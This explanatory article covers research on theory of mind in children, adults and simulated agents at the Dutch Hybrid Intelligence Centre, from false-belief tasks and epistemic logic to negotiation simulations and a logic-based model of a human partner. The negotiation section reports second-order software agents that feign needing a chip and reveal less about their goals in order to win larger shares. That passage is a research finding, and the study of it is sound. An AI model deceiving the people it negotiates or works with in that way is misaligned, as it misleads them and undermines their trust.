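# Theory of mind and higher-order social reasoning research in the Hybrid Intelligence Centre

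## What theory of mind is and how well people use it

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about the beliefs, desires, intentions and knowledge of others. People use it to make sense of what others have done and to guess what they will do next. Psychologists usually test it in children with a false-belief task, a story in which one character misses an event and the child must say where that character will look or what that character believes. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally thinks the marble is. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally still holds that false belief, while a child who says the box is reporting where the marble really is. Most children answer correctly from about the age of four.

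In *A human should decide*, an interview with the Groningen logician Rineke Verbrugge, Vlek (2024) adds a harder question about the same story: where does Sally think that Anne thinks the marble is? The answer is again the basket, because Sally did not see the marble being moved and has no reason to suppose that Anne thinks it is anywhere else.

Researchers call the depth of nesting the order of theory of mind. Zero-order reasoning concerns facts (the marble is in the box), first-order reasoning concerns what someone thinks, and second-order reasoning concerns what someone thinks that someone thinks. Higher-order, or recursive, theory of mind covers the second order and above. The two questions about Sally have the same right answer, so a child can get the second right by answering the first. Experiments on second-order reasoning therefore need stories in which the first-order and second-order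 questions have different answers.

### A logic of knowledge and belief

Epistemic logic is a formal language for statements of this kind. In it, $K_A p$ means "A knows that p" and $B_A p$ means "A believes that p", where p stands for a plain fact such as "the marble is in the basket". Either operator can also be placed in front of a formula that already contains one, and each added operator raises the order by one. For example, $B_A K_B p$ means "A believes that B knows that p".

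The formulas get their meaning from possible worlds, which are ways things could be. A model specifies which worlds each person regards as possible in each world. $B_A p$ is true in a world if p holds in every world that A regards as possible there. The Sally-Anne story needs two worlds, the real one with the marble in the box and another with the marble in the basket. Anne saw the move, so in each world she regards only that world as possible. In both worlds, Sally regards only the basket world as possible.

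The formula $B_S p$ (Sally believes that the marble is in the basket) is true in the real world because Sally's link from there leads to the basket world, where p holds. The formula $B_S B_A p$ is also true in the real world, because Anne's link from the basket world leads back to the basket world. So Sally believes that Anne believes that the marble is in the basket, although Anne does not actually believe this.

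Knowledge differs from belief in one condition, which is that the real world must be among the worlds the person regards as possible. Whatever holds in all of those worlds then holds in the real one too, so $K_A p$ implies p. The logic represents Sally's false belief by leaving the real world out of the worlds she regards as possible. $B_A K_B p$ can also be true while p is false, since A may be mistaken about what B knows.

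A group has common knowledge of p when everyone in the group knows p ($Ep$), everyone knows that everyone knows p ($EEp$), and so on without end. In terms of worlds, p must hold in every world reachable by following the members' links in any order, for any number of steps. If two colleagues each read in private that a meeting has moved, both know it, but neither knows that the other does. If someone announces the change while both are in the room, it becomes common knowledge.

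### The Centre and the earlier Groningen work

The Hybrid Intelligence Centre is a Dutch research programme on combining human and machine intelligence so that machines extend human abilities instead of replacing them. The Dutch Research Council (NWO) funds it for ten years (2019 to 2029) under its Gravitation scheme, and Frank van Harmelen of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam leads it. The University of Twente's *Hybrid Intelligence* page lists the founding partners as the Vrije Universiteit, the University of Amsterdam, TU Delft and the universities of Groningen, Leiden and Utrecht, with Twente as an associate partner since 2021. By December 2024 the Centre had approval for its second five years. Verbrugge, professor of logic and cognition at Groningen, co-founded the Centre and is its Director of Training and Education. Vlek reports that in this role she organises meetings for the Centre's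 PhD students and courses that outsiders can also take.

Most of the experiments with people, including the studies from 2011 to 2018 described below, were done before the Centre existed. Verbrugge's Vici grant, a separate personal grant from NWO, paid for a Groningen project on how children develop higher-order reasoning and where adults reach their limits.

### Adults in turn-taking games

Epistemic logic sets no limit on how deeply statements about knowledge can be nested. *Logic in the Lab* (Verbrugge, 2013) starts from this point to argue for experiments. The logic's agents are logically omniscient, meaning that they know every logical truth and can decide at once whether a formula with five nested operators about Ann, Bob and Carol is true. Game theory similarly assumes common knowledge that all players are rational. People meet neither standard. According to the University of Groningen's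 *Social Cognition* page, a computer program can apply any number of levels correctly, while humans frequently lose track beyond the second or third order.

Part of Verbrugge's evidence dated from 2011, when Meijering, van Rijn and colleagues, in *I Do Know What You Think I Think*, reported an experiment with 95 first-year psychology students. Each student played a series of short games against a computer. A game starts in cell A and can move on to B, C and D. The players take turns deciding whether to stop or go on, and each tries to end in the cell with the highest payoff for itself. One of the games had these payoffs:

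| Cell | Student's payoff | Computer's payoff | Who decides whether to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | Student |
| B | 4 | 2 | Computer |
| C | 1 | 3 | Student |
| D | 2 | 1 | Nobody; the game ends |

Game theory solves this by backward induction, working from the last decision to the first. At C the student would go on to D, since 2 is more than 1. If the computer takes this into account, it stops in B, where it gets 2 points instead of the 1 it would get in D. The student should therefore leave A and collect 4 points in B. A student who uses only first-order theory of mind assumes the computer will go for the 3 points in C, expects to end up in D with 2, and so stops at A with 3. The first move shows which order of reasoning the student has used.

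In an earlier experiment with these games, Hedden and Zhang found second-order reasoning in about 25% of games at the start and about 65% at the end. Meijering and colleagues suspected that the practice games partly explained the low rate at the start. In those games the computer's best move did not depend on the student's last decision, so first-order reasoning always worked and people later had to unlearn it. Meijering's team gave some students the same kind of practice and trained the others on games with one decision, then two, then three. Separately, some students had to predict the computer's move before making their own during the first of two blocks of 32 games.

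Students with stepwise training chose correctly in 89.8% of games, compared with 80% for the other students. Students who had to make predictions chose correctly in 88.7% of games, compared with 81.1% for those who did not. Most of the advantage from making predictions disappeared in the second block, when nobody had to predict any more, largely because the other students had caught up. The team also tried a more intuitive display, a marble run with trapdoors. *Logic in the Lab* says the display helped, but later analysis found no reliable effect of it, while still finding a benefit from stepwise training.

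Verbrugge reported that participants given all the aids together made the best decision more than 90% of the time. That is high for a task with a reputation for difficulty, though the participants were university students with tailored training. Eye-tracking indicated that most of them began at the first decision and reasoned forward for as long as they could, instead of starting at the end as the textbook prescribes.

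A correct answer doesn't show how a person reached it, so Verbrugge builds computational cognitive models, programs that simulate the steps of a person's thinking and make predictions that experiments can test. Her colleague Elske van der Vaart used a similar approach with a "virtual bird". Some biologists think the way certain birds hide food from onlookers is a sign that they reason about what the onlookers know. The virtual bird had only a realistic memory and a stress reaction to being watched, but it performed much like the real birds in several experiments.

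### Why five-year-olds answer one order too low

Children pass first-order stories at about four but need another one to three years to pass second-order ones. *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) presents two cognitive models of this delay and uses a story in which each order of reasoning gives a different answer. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves. His sister Ayla moves it to a toy box. Murat sees this through the window, but Ayla does not notice him. Later their mother finds the chocolate and puts it in the TV stand. The experimenter asks, "Where does Ayla think that Murat will look for the chocolate?" The right answer is the drawer. A child who says "toy box" has given a first-order answer, working out what Murat believes but not what Ayla thinks he believes. A child who says "TV stand" has given the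 chocolate's actual location.

Both models run in ACT-R, a general simulation of human memory and decision-making whose settings mostly come from earlier experiments. In the first model, the strategies are items in memory, and the model uses whichever is most active. An item's activation is $\ln(n/(1-d)) - d\ln(L)$, where n is how often the item has occurred, L is the time since it first appeared and d is the rate of decay. The model starts with a well-practised zero-order strategy. After each "wrong" feedback, it stores the strategy one order above the one it just used. In simulations of 100 children with 100 repetitions each, first-order answers overtook zero-order ones at around the twelfth repetition. Second-order answers drew level at about the 26th and were stable by the 50th.

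The second model learns by reinforcement. All three strategies are present from the start, each with a utility U that moves towards the reward R it receives: $U_n = U_{n-1} + \alpha(R_n - U_{n-1})$, where α is the learning rate. Failure lowers the utility of the zero-order strategy until it is close to that of the first-order one, and from then on noise determines which of the two is used. Unlike the memory model, this model therefore does not predict that most mistakes will be first-order.

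The team compared the predictions with the answers of 79 Dutch children aged five and six at a school in Groningen. Because the analysis concerned mistakes, it excluded the seven children who answered both of their second-order questions correctly. Among the other 72, 83% of answers were wrong. Of these wrong answers, 65% were first-order, 29% were zero-order, and the rest were "I don't know". Including the seven excluded children raises the share of correct answers from 17% to about a quarter.

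The result favours the memory model, with some reservations. That model predicts no zero-order answers at this stage, and Arslan and colleagues attribute the 29% they found to distraction or limits of working memory. The children also heard a first-order question just before the second-order one, which may have made a first-order answer more likely. The school was high-performing, with mostly well-off families, whereas preliminary results from low-income American preschools had shown the opposite pattern, with 60% zero-order answers.

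### Memory, sentence structure and practice

Arslan, Hohenberger and Verbrugge (2017), in *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*, studied two abilities that children may need to carry out a theory of mind strategy. One is understanding nested sentences, such as "a sheep that is pushing a monkey that is pushing a sheep". The other is working memory, which the team measured with two tests. In the simple test, children repeated lists of words. In the complex test, they heard a series of sentences, judged each as true or false, and recalled the sentences' last words in reverse order.

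The sample was 89 Turkish children aged four to eight. In the younger half, second-order scores correlated at 0.51 with the complex memory test, at 0.33 with nested sentences and at only 0.15 with the word lists. When the researchers held the complex memory score constant, the correlation with nested sentences fell to zero. When they held the nested sentence score constant, the correlation with complex memory was still 0.41. Complex working memory was also the main predictor in their regressions.

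Their explanation is a serial processing bottleneck. Working memory holds one chunk of information at a time, so a child has to take the nested question apart: Murat knows that the chocolate is in the toy box, Ayla does not know this, Ayla knows that he put it in the drawer, so Ayla thinks he will look in the drawer. The child has to store each intermediate result in long-term memory and retrieve it later, with a chance of error each time. With experience, the steps merge into a single rule. The data fit this account but are correlational, and the memory test was very hard for the younger children. The 41 children in that group averaged 0.34 points, so at most fourteen of them scored above zero.

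If experience merges the steps, practice should help. Arslan, Verbrugge and colleagues (2018), in *Accelerating the Development of Second‐Order False Belief Reasoning*, trained 106 five-year-olds in four groups. Three groups practised on second-order stories. Correct answers rose from 31% to 68% in the group given feedback with explanations, from 25% to 49% in the group told only "correct" or "wrong", and from 33% to 55% in the group given no feedback. The control group, which heard stories that did not involve theory of mind, went from 29% to 35%. The gains remained four months after the first test.

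The authors conclude that five-year-olds fail because they lack experience, and the size of the gains supports this. The results of the group without feedback are harder to reconcile with the 2017 memory model, in which hearing "wrong" moves a child up an order. These children never heard it, yet they gained 22 points, close to the 24 points of the group given only feedback, though well short of the 37 points of the group given explanations. They did have to answer "why" questions about the stories, and explaining their answers may account for part of their gain.

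### Detecting lies

Outside the laboratory, people can use theory of mind to notice that someone is lying. Yeter, Kooi and colleagues, including Verbrugge, tested this in *It takes one to know one* (2025) with 128 Dutch-speaking children aged 4 to 14 at science festivals in Groningen and Amsterdam. The paper lists no funder, so it is uncertain whether the study is a result of the Centre, although Vlek mentions lie detection as one of her group's topics.

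In the test story, a mother finds a half-eaten apple in her bed and asks her two sons who put something there. Peter says that he did not put anything in her bed. Tom says that he did not put an apple in her bed. The mother never mentioned an apple, so Tom has given himself away, which the researchers call semantic leakage. Of the children, 87% named Tom, but some gave reasons such as the colour of his shirt, and 73% both named Tom and pointed to the leak. That share rose from one of the four five-year-olds to 90% at age nine and 100% from age twelve.

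The children also heard the chocolate story. Of those who could explain the first-order answer, 79% could explain the lie, compared with 43% of those who could not. After a correction for age, their odds were still about three times as high, though the estimate is rough because the weaker group had only 21 children (the 95% interval runs from 1.03 to 8.85). Second-order scores did not improve the prediction. This makes sense, because catching Tom only requires realising that he knows something he should not. Tom's own task is harder because he has to keep track of what his mother thinks he knows, and earlier research links avoiding such slips to second-order theory of mind. Yeter and colleagues suggest that telling and detecting lies draw on the same cognitive mechanisms, but they did not test the same children on both.

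### From stories to games, and to machines

In the populations studied, most children answer second-order story questions well by the age of eight. In turn-taking games that require second-order reasoning, children between eight and ten do only slightly better than chance. For this reason, Verbrugge describes theory of mind as very domain-specific.

The experiments suggest that the difference arises partly because story questions give people more help than games do. A story question spells out the nesting ("where does Ayla think that Murat will look"), and the narrator has already said who saw what. A player gets at most a general rule, such as the statement in the Groningen games' instructions that the computer takes the player's last choice into account. In each new game, the player has to apply that rule unprompted, work out the computer's decision from the payoffs, and use it to choose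 a move. Students did better when asked to predict the computer's move, which fits this explanation because the request supplies the missing question. Habit also plays a part, since first-order reasoning takes less effort and is often good enough, and students who had practised on games where it always worked were slower to give it up.

Even success in stories is less universal than studies of schoolchildren suggest. In *Literacy predicts performance on a second-order false-belief task*, Gedik, De la Garza and Dabrowska (2026) read the chocolate story and one other to 41 illiterate and 35 literate women in Ankara. The literate women scored 81% and the illiterate women 20.5%, and reading fluency was the best predictor of performance. Part of the gap has little to do with nested beliefs, because the scoring also required correct answers to control questions, and the illiterate women answered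 the factual question correctly only 46% of the time. On the second-order question alone, the literate women scored 84% and the illiterate women 51%. The literate women also had about seventeen more years of schooling, so reading itself may not be the cause.

The perfectly logical agent of epistemic logic is therefore a poor model of people for a machine that must predict them. In the game above, a program that relies on backward induction predicts that its human opponent will leave A. An opponent who reasons one order lower stays there, so the program repeatedly mispredicts that person's move. Verbrugge tells Vlek that one could program a computer to reason about a perfectly logical human, but that people are far from perfectly logical. She wants to learn how humans acquire theory of mind in order to teach it to computers, though whether AI needs it is disputed.

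When five-year-olds made mistakes, they mostly reasoned one order too low. A program that estimated a partner's order from earlier choices could predict such mistakes as well as correct moves. It would have to keep revising the estimate, because twenty practice games, a single question or the opponent can change the order a person uses. In *Training the use of theory of mind using artificial agents*, people who knew that they faced second- and third-order software agents went up to fourth-order reasoning.

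## Simulated agents that reason about each other, 2013 to 2022

Harmen de Weerd, Verbrugge and Bart Verheij, all at Groningen, built programs that keep revising such an estimate while they play. They wanted to find out when higher-order theory of mind is useful. People have the ability, other animals apparently lack it, and it takes effort, so it ought to be worth the effort in some situations. With simulated players, called agents, researchers can set each player's order of theory of mind exactly, which they cannot do with people. Verbrugge's Vici grant funded this work and is credited even in the 2022 paper, which appeared three years into the Centre's own funding period.

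### How the agents work

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, set out the model for games in which two players move at the same time. An agent's "beliefs" are tables of probabilities. The zero-order table $b^{(0)}$ gives the probability of each move by the opponent, and the agent learns it purely from the opponent's past moves. It then computes a value for each of its own moves a,

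$$V(a) = \sum_x b^{(0)}(x)\,\pi(a,x)$$

where $\pi(a,x)$ is the payoff of playing a against x, and plays the move with the highest value.

A first-order agent has an additional table, $b^{(1)}$, with the probabilities that it thinks the opponent assigns to the agent's own moves. It predicts a single move for the opponent by putting this table into the same formula and working out what it would do in the opponent's place. A second-order agent adds a table $b^{(2)}$ and treats the opponent as a first-order agent, which predicts the other player's move before choosing its own. Each further order adds another table and another round of the same reasoning.

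No agent knows its opponent's order. For each order k from one upwards it keeps a confidence $c_k$ between 0 and 1, and it mixes the predictions into its beliefs with the rule

$$U(b, x^*, w)(x) = \begin{cases}(1-w)\,b(x) + w & \text{if } x = x^*\\ (1-w)\,b(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $x^*$ is the predicted move and w is the weight it receives. The agent starts from $b^{(0)}$, mixes in the first-order prediction with weight $c_1$, then the second-order prediction with weight $c_2$, and so on.

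After each round, the agent updates its tables with the same rule, using its learning speed λ as the weight and the move a player actually made as $x^*$. Even-numbered tables describe the opponent's moves, so they shift towards what the opponent played, while odd-numbered tables shift towards what the agent played. An agent with λ = 1 considers only the last round, and one with λ = 0 never learns.

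The agent's confidence $c_k$ in $k$th-order theory of mind becomes $(1-\lambda)c_k + \lambda$ after a correct prediction and $(1-\lambda)c_k$ after a wrong one. If a lower order of theory of mind made the same correct prediction, $c_k$ does not change. This keeps the agent from attributing a higher order of theory of mind to an opponent than is needed to explain the opponent's moves.

### One round of rock-paper-scissors

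A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. In an example from the 2013 paper, an agent has these tables:

| Table | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b^{(0)}$, about the opponent's move | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| $b^{(1)}$, what the opponent expects of the agent | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| $b^{(2)}$, what the opponent thinks the agent expects of it | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

A zero-order agent uses only the first row. Rock is worth 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, paper 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and scissors 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the agent plays paper.

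At order one, the agent looks at the game from the opponent's position and uses the second row. For the opponent, rock is worth −0.4, paper 0.3 and scissors 0.1, so the agent predicts paper. Its confidence $c_1$ is 0.9, which raises its probability for paper from 0.3 to 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 = 0.93 and leaves 0.05 for rock and 0.02 for scissors. Scissors is now worth 0.93 − 0.05 = 0.88 to the agent, so it plays scissors.

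At order two, the agent begins with the third row. Its own best move against those probabilities would be rock, so a first-order opponent would predict rock. The agent assumes the opponent has a confidence of 0.8 in this prediction. Mixing the prediction into the second row with that weight gives 0.88 for rock, 0.10 for paper and 0.02 for scissors, to which the opponent's best reply is paper. The second-order prediction therefore agrees with the first-order one. With $c_2$ = 0.1, the probability of paper rises only slightly, to 0.937, and the agent again plays scissors.

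Suppose the opponent does play paper and λ is 0.6. Then $c_1$ rises to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.96, while $c_2$ stays at 0.1 because first-order reasoning was enough. The zero-order probability of paper rises from 0.3 to 0.72. In the second row, the probability of scissors, the agent's own move, rises from 0.1 to 0.64.

### Competitive games

De Weerd's team ran these agents against each other in rock-paper-scissors, two five-move versions of it, and a game called Limited Bidding. In the first five-move version, each move loses to exactly one other move. In the second, rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, each move loses to two. In Limited Bidding, each player has five tokens, worth 1 to 5, and bids a different one in each of five rounds. Agents played the same opponent 20 times in a row, or 50 times in Limited Bidding.

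In rock-paper-scissors, first-order agents beat zero-order opponents on average whenever their own learning speed was above 0.1. Second-order agents did almost as well against first-order ones. The gains shrank at higher orders, with third-order agents beating second-order agents by a small margin and fourth-order agents beating third-order ones only when they learned faster. Limited Bidding followed the same pattern. On a scale from −1 to 1, the third-order agent's average score exceeded 0.1 only against an opponent that did not learn.

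The gains also shrank in the first game with five possible moves, so the limit of three different predictions in a three-move game does not explain the pattern. De Weerd and colleagues attribute it to the behaviour of the second-order opponent. As both players move to higher orders of reasoning, the third-order agent eventually plays at an order that its opponent cannot model. The opponent's predictions then all fail, so it loses confidence in them and falls back to zero-order play. When the third-order agent adapts, the opponent's predictions start working again and it returns to higher orders. These constant changes make the opponent hard to exploit.

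The advantage depends on opponents being predictable. An agent that moves at random cannot lose any of these games on average, whatever the other player's order of theory of mind. In rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, where an opponent may have two equally good replies, theory of mind helped less, and slow-learning second-order agents even lost to first-order ones. In additional experiments with simple games such as rock-paper-scissors, remembering more of the opponent's past moves helped more than modelling its beliefs. In Limited Bidding, theory of mind had benefits beyond those of memory.

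### Cooperation and negotiation

The team also simulated a cooperative setting, the tacit communication game, in which partners have to understand each other without agreed signals. According to the summary in *Negotiating with other minds* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015), higher-order theory of mind helped agents reach a cooperative solution more quickly. The benefit of higher orders was typically smaller than in competitive games.

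Negotiation combines cooperation and competition, since the parties can work together to increase the total gain but each wants a larger share of it. The team studied it with Colored Trails, a board game that other researchers had designed for this purpose. In the two-player version, each player starts with four coloured chips in the centre of a 5 by 5 board of coloured tiles, and hands in a chip of the matching colour to step onto a tile. Each player has a goal tile three or four steps away and does not know the other's goal. The players take turns proposing a redistribution of the chips until one of them accepts or withdraws. A player earns 100 points for each step towards the goal, another 500 for reaching it and 50 for each unused chip. Both players lose one point for every round of bargaining.

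After a first version in *Higher-order theory of mind in negotiations under incomplete information* (2013), the 2015 paper reported ten runs of 1,000 games for each pairing, with a new board for every game. A zero-order agent learns only which kinds of offers its partner accepts. Two such agents did very well when both had a learning speed of about 0.2, together gaining over 400 points in 4.4 turns on average. However, each could gain more for itself by learning more slowly and so conceding less. If both stop learning, they repeat their opening demands and reach no deal. The paper compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

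First-order agents can infer their partner's goal from its offers. For each of the twelve possible goals, the agent calculates how much the partner would gain from its latest offer. The agent rules out goals for which the partner would gain nothing, and lowers the probability of goals for which the partner could have made a better offer. In one example, a partner asks for a black chip in return for a grey one. The partner would gain 600 points from this trade if its goal were in the bottom right corner, but only 50 if its goal were in the bottom left corner. The bottom left goal is unlikely because offering a white chip instead would have gained the partner 150 points.

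This prevents talks from breaking down, but the first-order agent gains little from it. Because it adjusts its offers to what the partner wants, a stubborn zero-order partner has no reason to concede and ends up with the larger share. Unlike in rock-paper-scissors, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the first-order agent's effort to save the deal benefits both agents, but its partner more.

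A second-order agent takes into account that a first-order partner infers goals from its offers. It can choose an offer that rules out five possible goals, which helps the partner decide what to propose, or one that rules out only two, which reveals less. It can also pretend to need a chip so that the partner offers more for it. Second-order agents typically got more than their first-order partners, regardless of learning speed, and two second-order agents split the gains fairly evenly. Second-order reasoning gave no further benefit against zero-order partners, presumably because they don't infer goals from offers.

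Contrary to the team's expectation, theory of mind did not raise the joint score. The best total for two second-order agents was lower than for two zero-order agents, partly because the second-order agents bargained for longer. Theory of mind did provide stability, because the learning speed that was best for an individual second-order agent was also best for the pair.

### Unpredictable environments

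By this point the value of each order of theory of mind seemed to depend on the type of game. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, kept the game the same and varied how much changed between rounds. In this version of Colored Trails, two rivals each make one offer to a responder, who accepts the better offer or neither. Every player can see all the goals. A player scores 50 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for each step short of it and gains 5 for each spare chip.

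One of the paper's examples shows how first-order theory of mind helps an agent. A zero-order agent has two offers that would each raise its own score by 70 points. One would cost the responder 10 points and the other would gain it 55, but the agent ignores the responder's score and picks at random. A first-order rival can predict this. If it also offers the responder 55 points, it gains 75 if the offer is accepted, but it loses the deal one time in four, so its expected gain is 56.25. If it offers 60, it is certain to gain 70.

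The agents played 1,000 practice games and then one game that counted, and the team repeated this 5,000 times for each setting. When the board, chips and goals stayed the same in every game, a zero-order agent facing a zero-order rival gained 14.8 points and a first-order agent gained 16.8. When the goals changed from game to game, the zero-order agent gained only a little, and the first-order agent's advantage grew. When the board and chips changed too, the zero-order agent gained 0 points and the first-order agent gained 22.0. Second- and third-order reasoning brought smaller additional gains, and fourth-order reasoning brought no further gain.

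Much of the benefit went to the responder. In the unchanging setting, two zero-order rivals gained 15.0 points each and the responder gained 21.4. With two second-order rivals, each rival gained slightly less, 14.4, and the responder gained more, 28.1.

De Weerd and colleagues used this result to reinterpret the earlier ones. In their interpretation, the benefit of theory of mind depends on how well an agent can predict others without considering their minds, and the type of game matters mainly because it affects that. Simple learning fails against competitors, who try to be unpredictable, so theory of mind helps more there than with cooperating partners, who try to be predictable. When two negotiators exchange offers repeatedly on one board, a zero-order agent has time to learn what its partner will accept, which may be why higher orders of theory of mind did not consistently bring higher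 scores in the two-player version. The team varied predictability only in the negotiation game, so it did not test this explanation in the competitive and cooperative games.

The zero-order agent's score of 0 also depends on how the team let it learn. It kept separate statistics for every combination of board, chips and the responder's goal. With $5^{25}$ possible boards, it practically never saw the same one twice, so it kept asking for all of the responder's chips. The zero-order agents of 2015 also faced a new board in every game, but they grouped offers into 25 classes by how many chips each side would give, and traded profitably using these classes. Grouping offers this way would probably have helped the 2022 agent too. Theory of mind is one way to apply experience to new situations, and the simulations overstate its value if the agent without it has no simpler way to do so.

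The usefulness of theory of mind also depends on what makes a game unpredictable. A new board helps the first-order agent because the agent can see the board and work out what others will want. Theory of mind became less useful in rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, where the uncertainty came from an opponent choosing at random between equally good moves.

### People against the agents

Because the researchers know each agent's order of theory of mind, they can also use the agents to study people. In *Savvy software agents can encourage the use of second-order theory of mind*, De Weerd, Broers and Verbrugge (2015) had 27 Groningen students each play 24 games of two-player Colored Trails, with eight games against a zero-order agent, eight against a first-order agent and eight against a second-order agent. The students knew they would meet different "clients" but not that these differed in order.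 To estimate how the students reasoned, the team ran their offers through a third-order agent and recorded its confidence in each lower order.

The students' offers resembled first- and second-order play more than zero-order play. Their similarity to second-order play rose significantly within eight games when the opponent was a second-order agent, whereas people in earlier experiments with strategic games had typically needed many trials. Students scored 60 points more than the zero-order agents, 50 fewer than the first-order agents, and about the same as the second-order agents. Deals with second-order agents also tended to waste less, although in every case another division of the chips would have raised one side's score without lowering the other's.

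A weakness of this method is that the third-order agent could only choose between orders of theory of mind, so a person following some simpler habit would still receive a score for each order. In *Estimating the Use of Higher-Order Theory of Mind Using Computational Agents*, Verbrugge, de Weerd and Diepgrond (2018) used Bayesian model selection, which compares how well different strategies account for a person's moves, and included a simple reactive strategy among the candidates. The game was matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match, the other if they differ. Many children and adults appeared to use theory of mind, but the method also often classified players as only reacting to the previous round. Verbrugge and her colleagues suggest that people may not primarily use theory of mind to compete.

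With only two moves, different strategies often lead to the same choice. Kim Veltman, de Weerd and Verbrugge therefore chose the Mod game for *Training the use of theory of mind using artificial agents* (2019). Players pick a number from 1 to 24 and score by picking exactly one more than the opponent (1 beats 24). Suppose a player chose 10 in the last round, the opponent chose 4, and predictions are based only on that round. A zero-order player expects another 4 and picks 5. A first-order player expects the opponent to prepare for another 10 by picking 11, and so picks 12. Second-, third- and fourth-order players pick 7, 14 and 9. All five choices differ, whereas some would coincide in rock-paper-scissors.

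The agents in this study pick number i with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V(i)/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{V(j)/\beta}}$$

where β sets the amount of noise. Without noise, a single slip by a participant would rule out a strategy completely. The participants who reached fourth-order play against agents that they knew to be second- and third-order also scored higher as a result.

The candidate strategies again included simple habits, such as adding a fixed number to one's own last choice or to the opponent's. Some of these are hard to tell apart from theory of mind. For example, a person who always adds three to the opponent's last number makes the same moves as a fully confident second-order agent with λ = 1. Their moves differ only when the agent's confidence shifts or when it remembers more than one round. A high estimated order is therefore better evidence of reasoning if it changes with the opponent,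 as it did in this study.

In 2022, de Weerd and colleagues still left for future work the question of whether such practice carries over to real negotiations, such as talks about a smoking ban.

### The evolutionary argument

The simulations were meant to help explain why humans evolved higher-order theory of mind. The competitive games tested the idea that social intelligence evolved for outwitting rivals, and the communication game addressed the idea that it evolved for cooperation. Colored Trails tested a link to mixed-motive settings that Verbrugge had discussed in 2009. Since higher-order theory of mind helped in all three settings, the results do not favour one explanation over the others. A more general explanation, suggested in the 2022 paper, is that the ability may have evolved to help people survive in complex and unpredictable environments.

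The simulations show that higher-order theory of mind can help agents in the games researchers chose, but not why the ability evolved. They do not penalize agents for the resources that reasoning uses, although de Weerd and colleagues acknowledge that second-order theory of mind probably requires extra resources. With such a penalty, small gains such as those from third-order theory of mind could easily disappear. In the negotiation papers, "evolutionary pressure" means only that agents with a different learning speed would score higher, and no agents reproduced or died out in the simulations.

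Other researchers modeled evolutionary selection, with mixed results. According to the summary in *Negotiating with other minds*, Devaine and colleagues found that only the highest-order agents survived in a competitive hide-and-seek game, but that a population playing a cooperative game settled at two-thirds second-order and one-third first-order agents. Franke and Galeazzi found that agents without theory of mind can sometimes invade a population of only high-level reasoners.

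Unpredictability also does not explain the difference between species. Other primates live in groups with changing rivals and allies, yet there is no good evidence that they reason beyond the first order. An evolutionary account would have to show that simple learning failed more often for early humans than for other primates, and that the benefits of the extra reasoning outweighed its demands.

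## Models of human partners built in the Centre, 2022 to 2026

De Weerd's agents kept a few tables of probabilities about one opponent in a game with fixed moves. A program that works beside a doctor for months accumulates information about many people and subjects, and tracking exactly what each person believes soon takes a lot of computation. Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016) analysed this difficulty in *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, as part of a project in Amsterdam and Nijmegen outside the Centre. In their model, an observer starts with a description of a situation, watches a series of actions, and must then say whether a statement about someone's beliefs is true. They proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and no known method solves every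 case in a reasonable time.

The problem is hard because the number of possible worlds can grow exponentially. If each action could be any of e different events, it can multiply the number of worlds by e, so u actions can multiply it by $e^u$. With four possible events per action, ten actions can turn one world into more than a million. The problem is intractable even for statements about what one person believes, and it becomes manageable when e and u are small, however deep the nesting. The order of theory of mind is therefore not the source of the difficulty, though people may still struggle with deep nesting for other reasons, such as limited working memory.

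### ToMA: summaries in place of single beliefs

Emre Erdogan, a PhD student at Utrecht, led the Centre's main attempt to avoid this problem. Pınar Yolum of Utrecht and Verbrugge supervised the project, Frank Dignum of Umeå co-supervised it, and the Centre funded it. *Abstracting Minds* (Erdogan, Dignum and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a software agent should condense its many beliefs about a partner into a few abstractions, such as trust or respect. In one example, an agent knows that a doctor graduated with distinction from a top medical school, believes she has a perfect diagnostic record, and knows she has won an award. It condenses these into "she is an excellent doctor" and then into "I respect her". In a later disagreement, it needs only the last of these. It can also run the same steps from her position to estimate whether she respects it.

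The journal version, *TOMA* (Erdogan, Dignum and colleagues, 2025), puts the idea into epistemic logic. It uses the operators $K_X$ and $B_X$ for each agent or person X, and whatever X knows, X also believes. An abstraction is a relation such as Trust(X,Y), "X trusts Y". Abstraction rules derive abstractions from beliefs, knowledge or other abstractions, and action rules state what the agent does when it holds certain beliefs. Much of the work is done by one principle, which says that belief is closed under implication:

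$$B_X(\varphi \to \psi) \to (B_X\varphi \to B_X\psi)$$

If X believes that φ implies ψ, and X believes φ, then X believes ψ. A matching principle holds for knowledge.

The paper's running example is a software agent A and a human doctor D who diagnose a patient C together. D interviews and examines the patient, while A analyses test results such as scans. In one case the patient lies to the doctor:

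| Line | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $B_A\,Lie(C,D)$ | A believes that the patient is lying to the doctor. |
| 2 | $B_A(Lie(C,D) \to \neg Trust(C,D))$ | A believes that if the patient lies to the doctor, he does not trust her. |
| 3 | $B_A B_D\,Trust(C,D)$ | A believes that the doctor believes that the patient trusts her. |
| 4 | $B_A \neg Trust(C,D)$ | A believes that the patient does not trust the doctor. |
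| 5 | $B_A B_D\,Trust(C,D) \wedge B_A \neg Trust(C,D) \to Warn$ | If A believes that the doctor is wrong about the patient's trust, A warns her. |
| 6 | $Warn$ | A warns the doctor that the patient does not trust her. |

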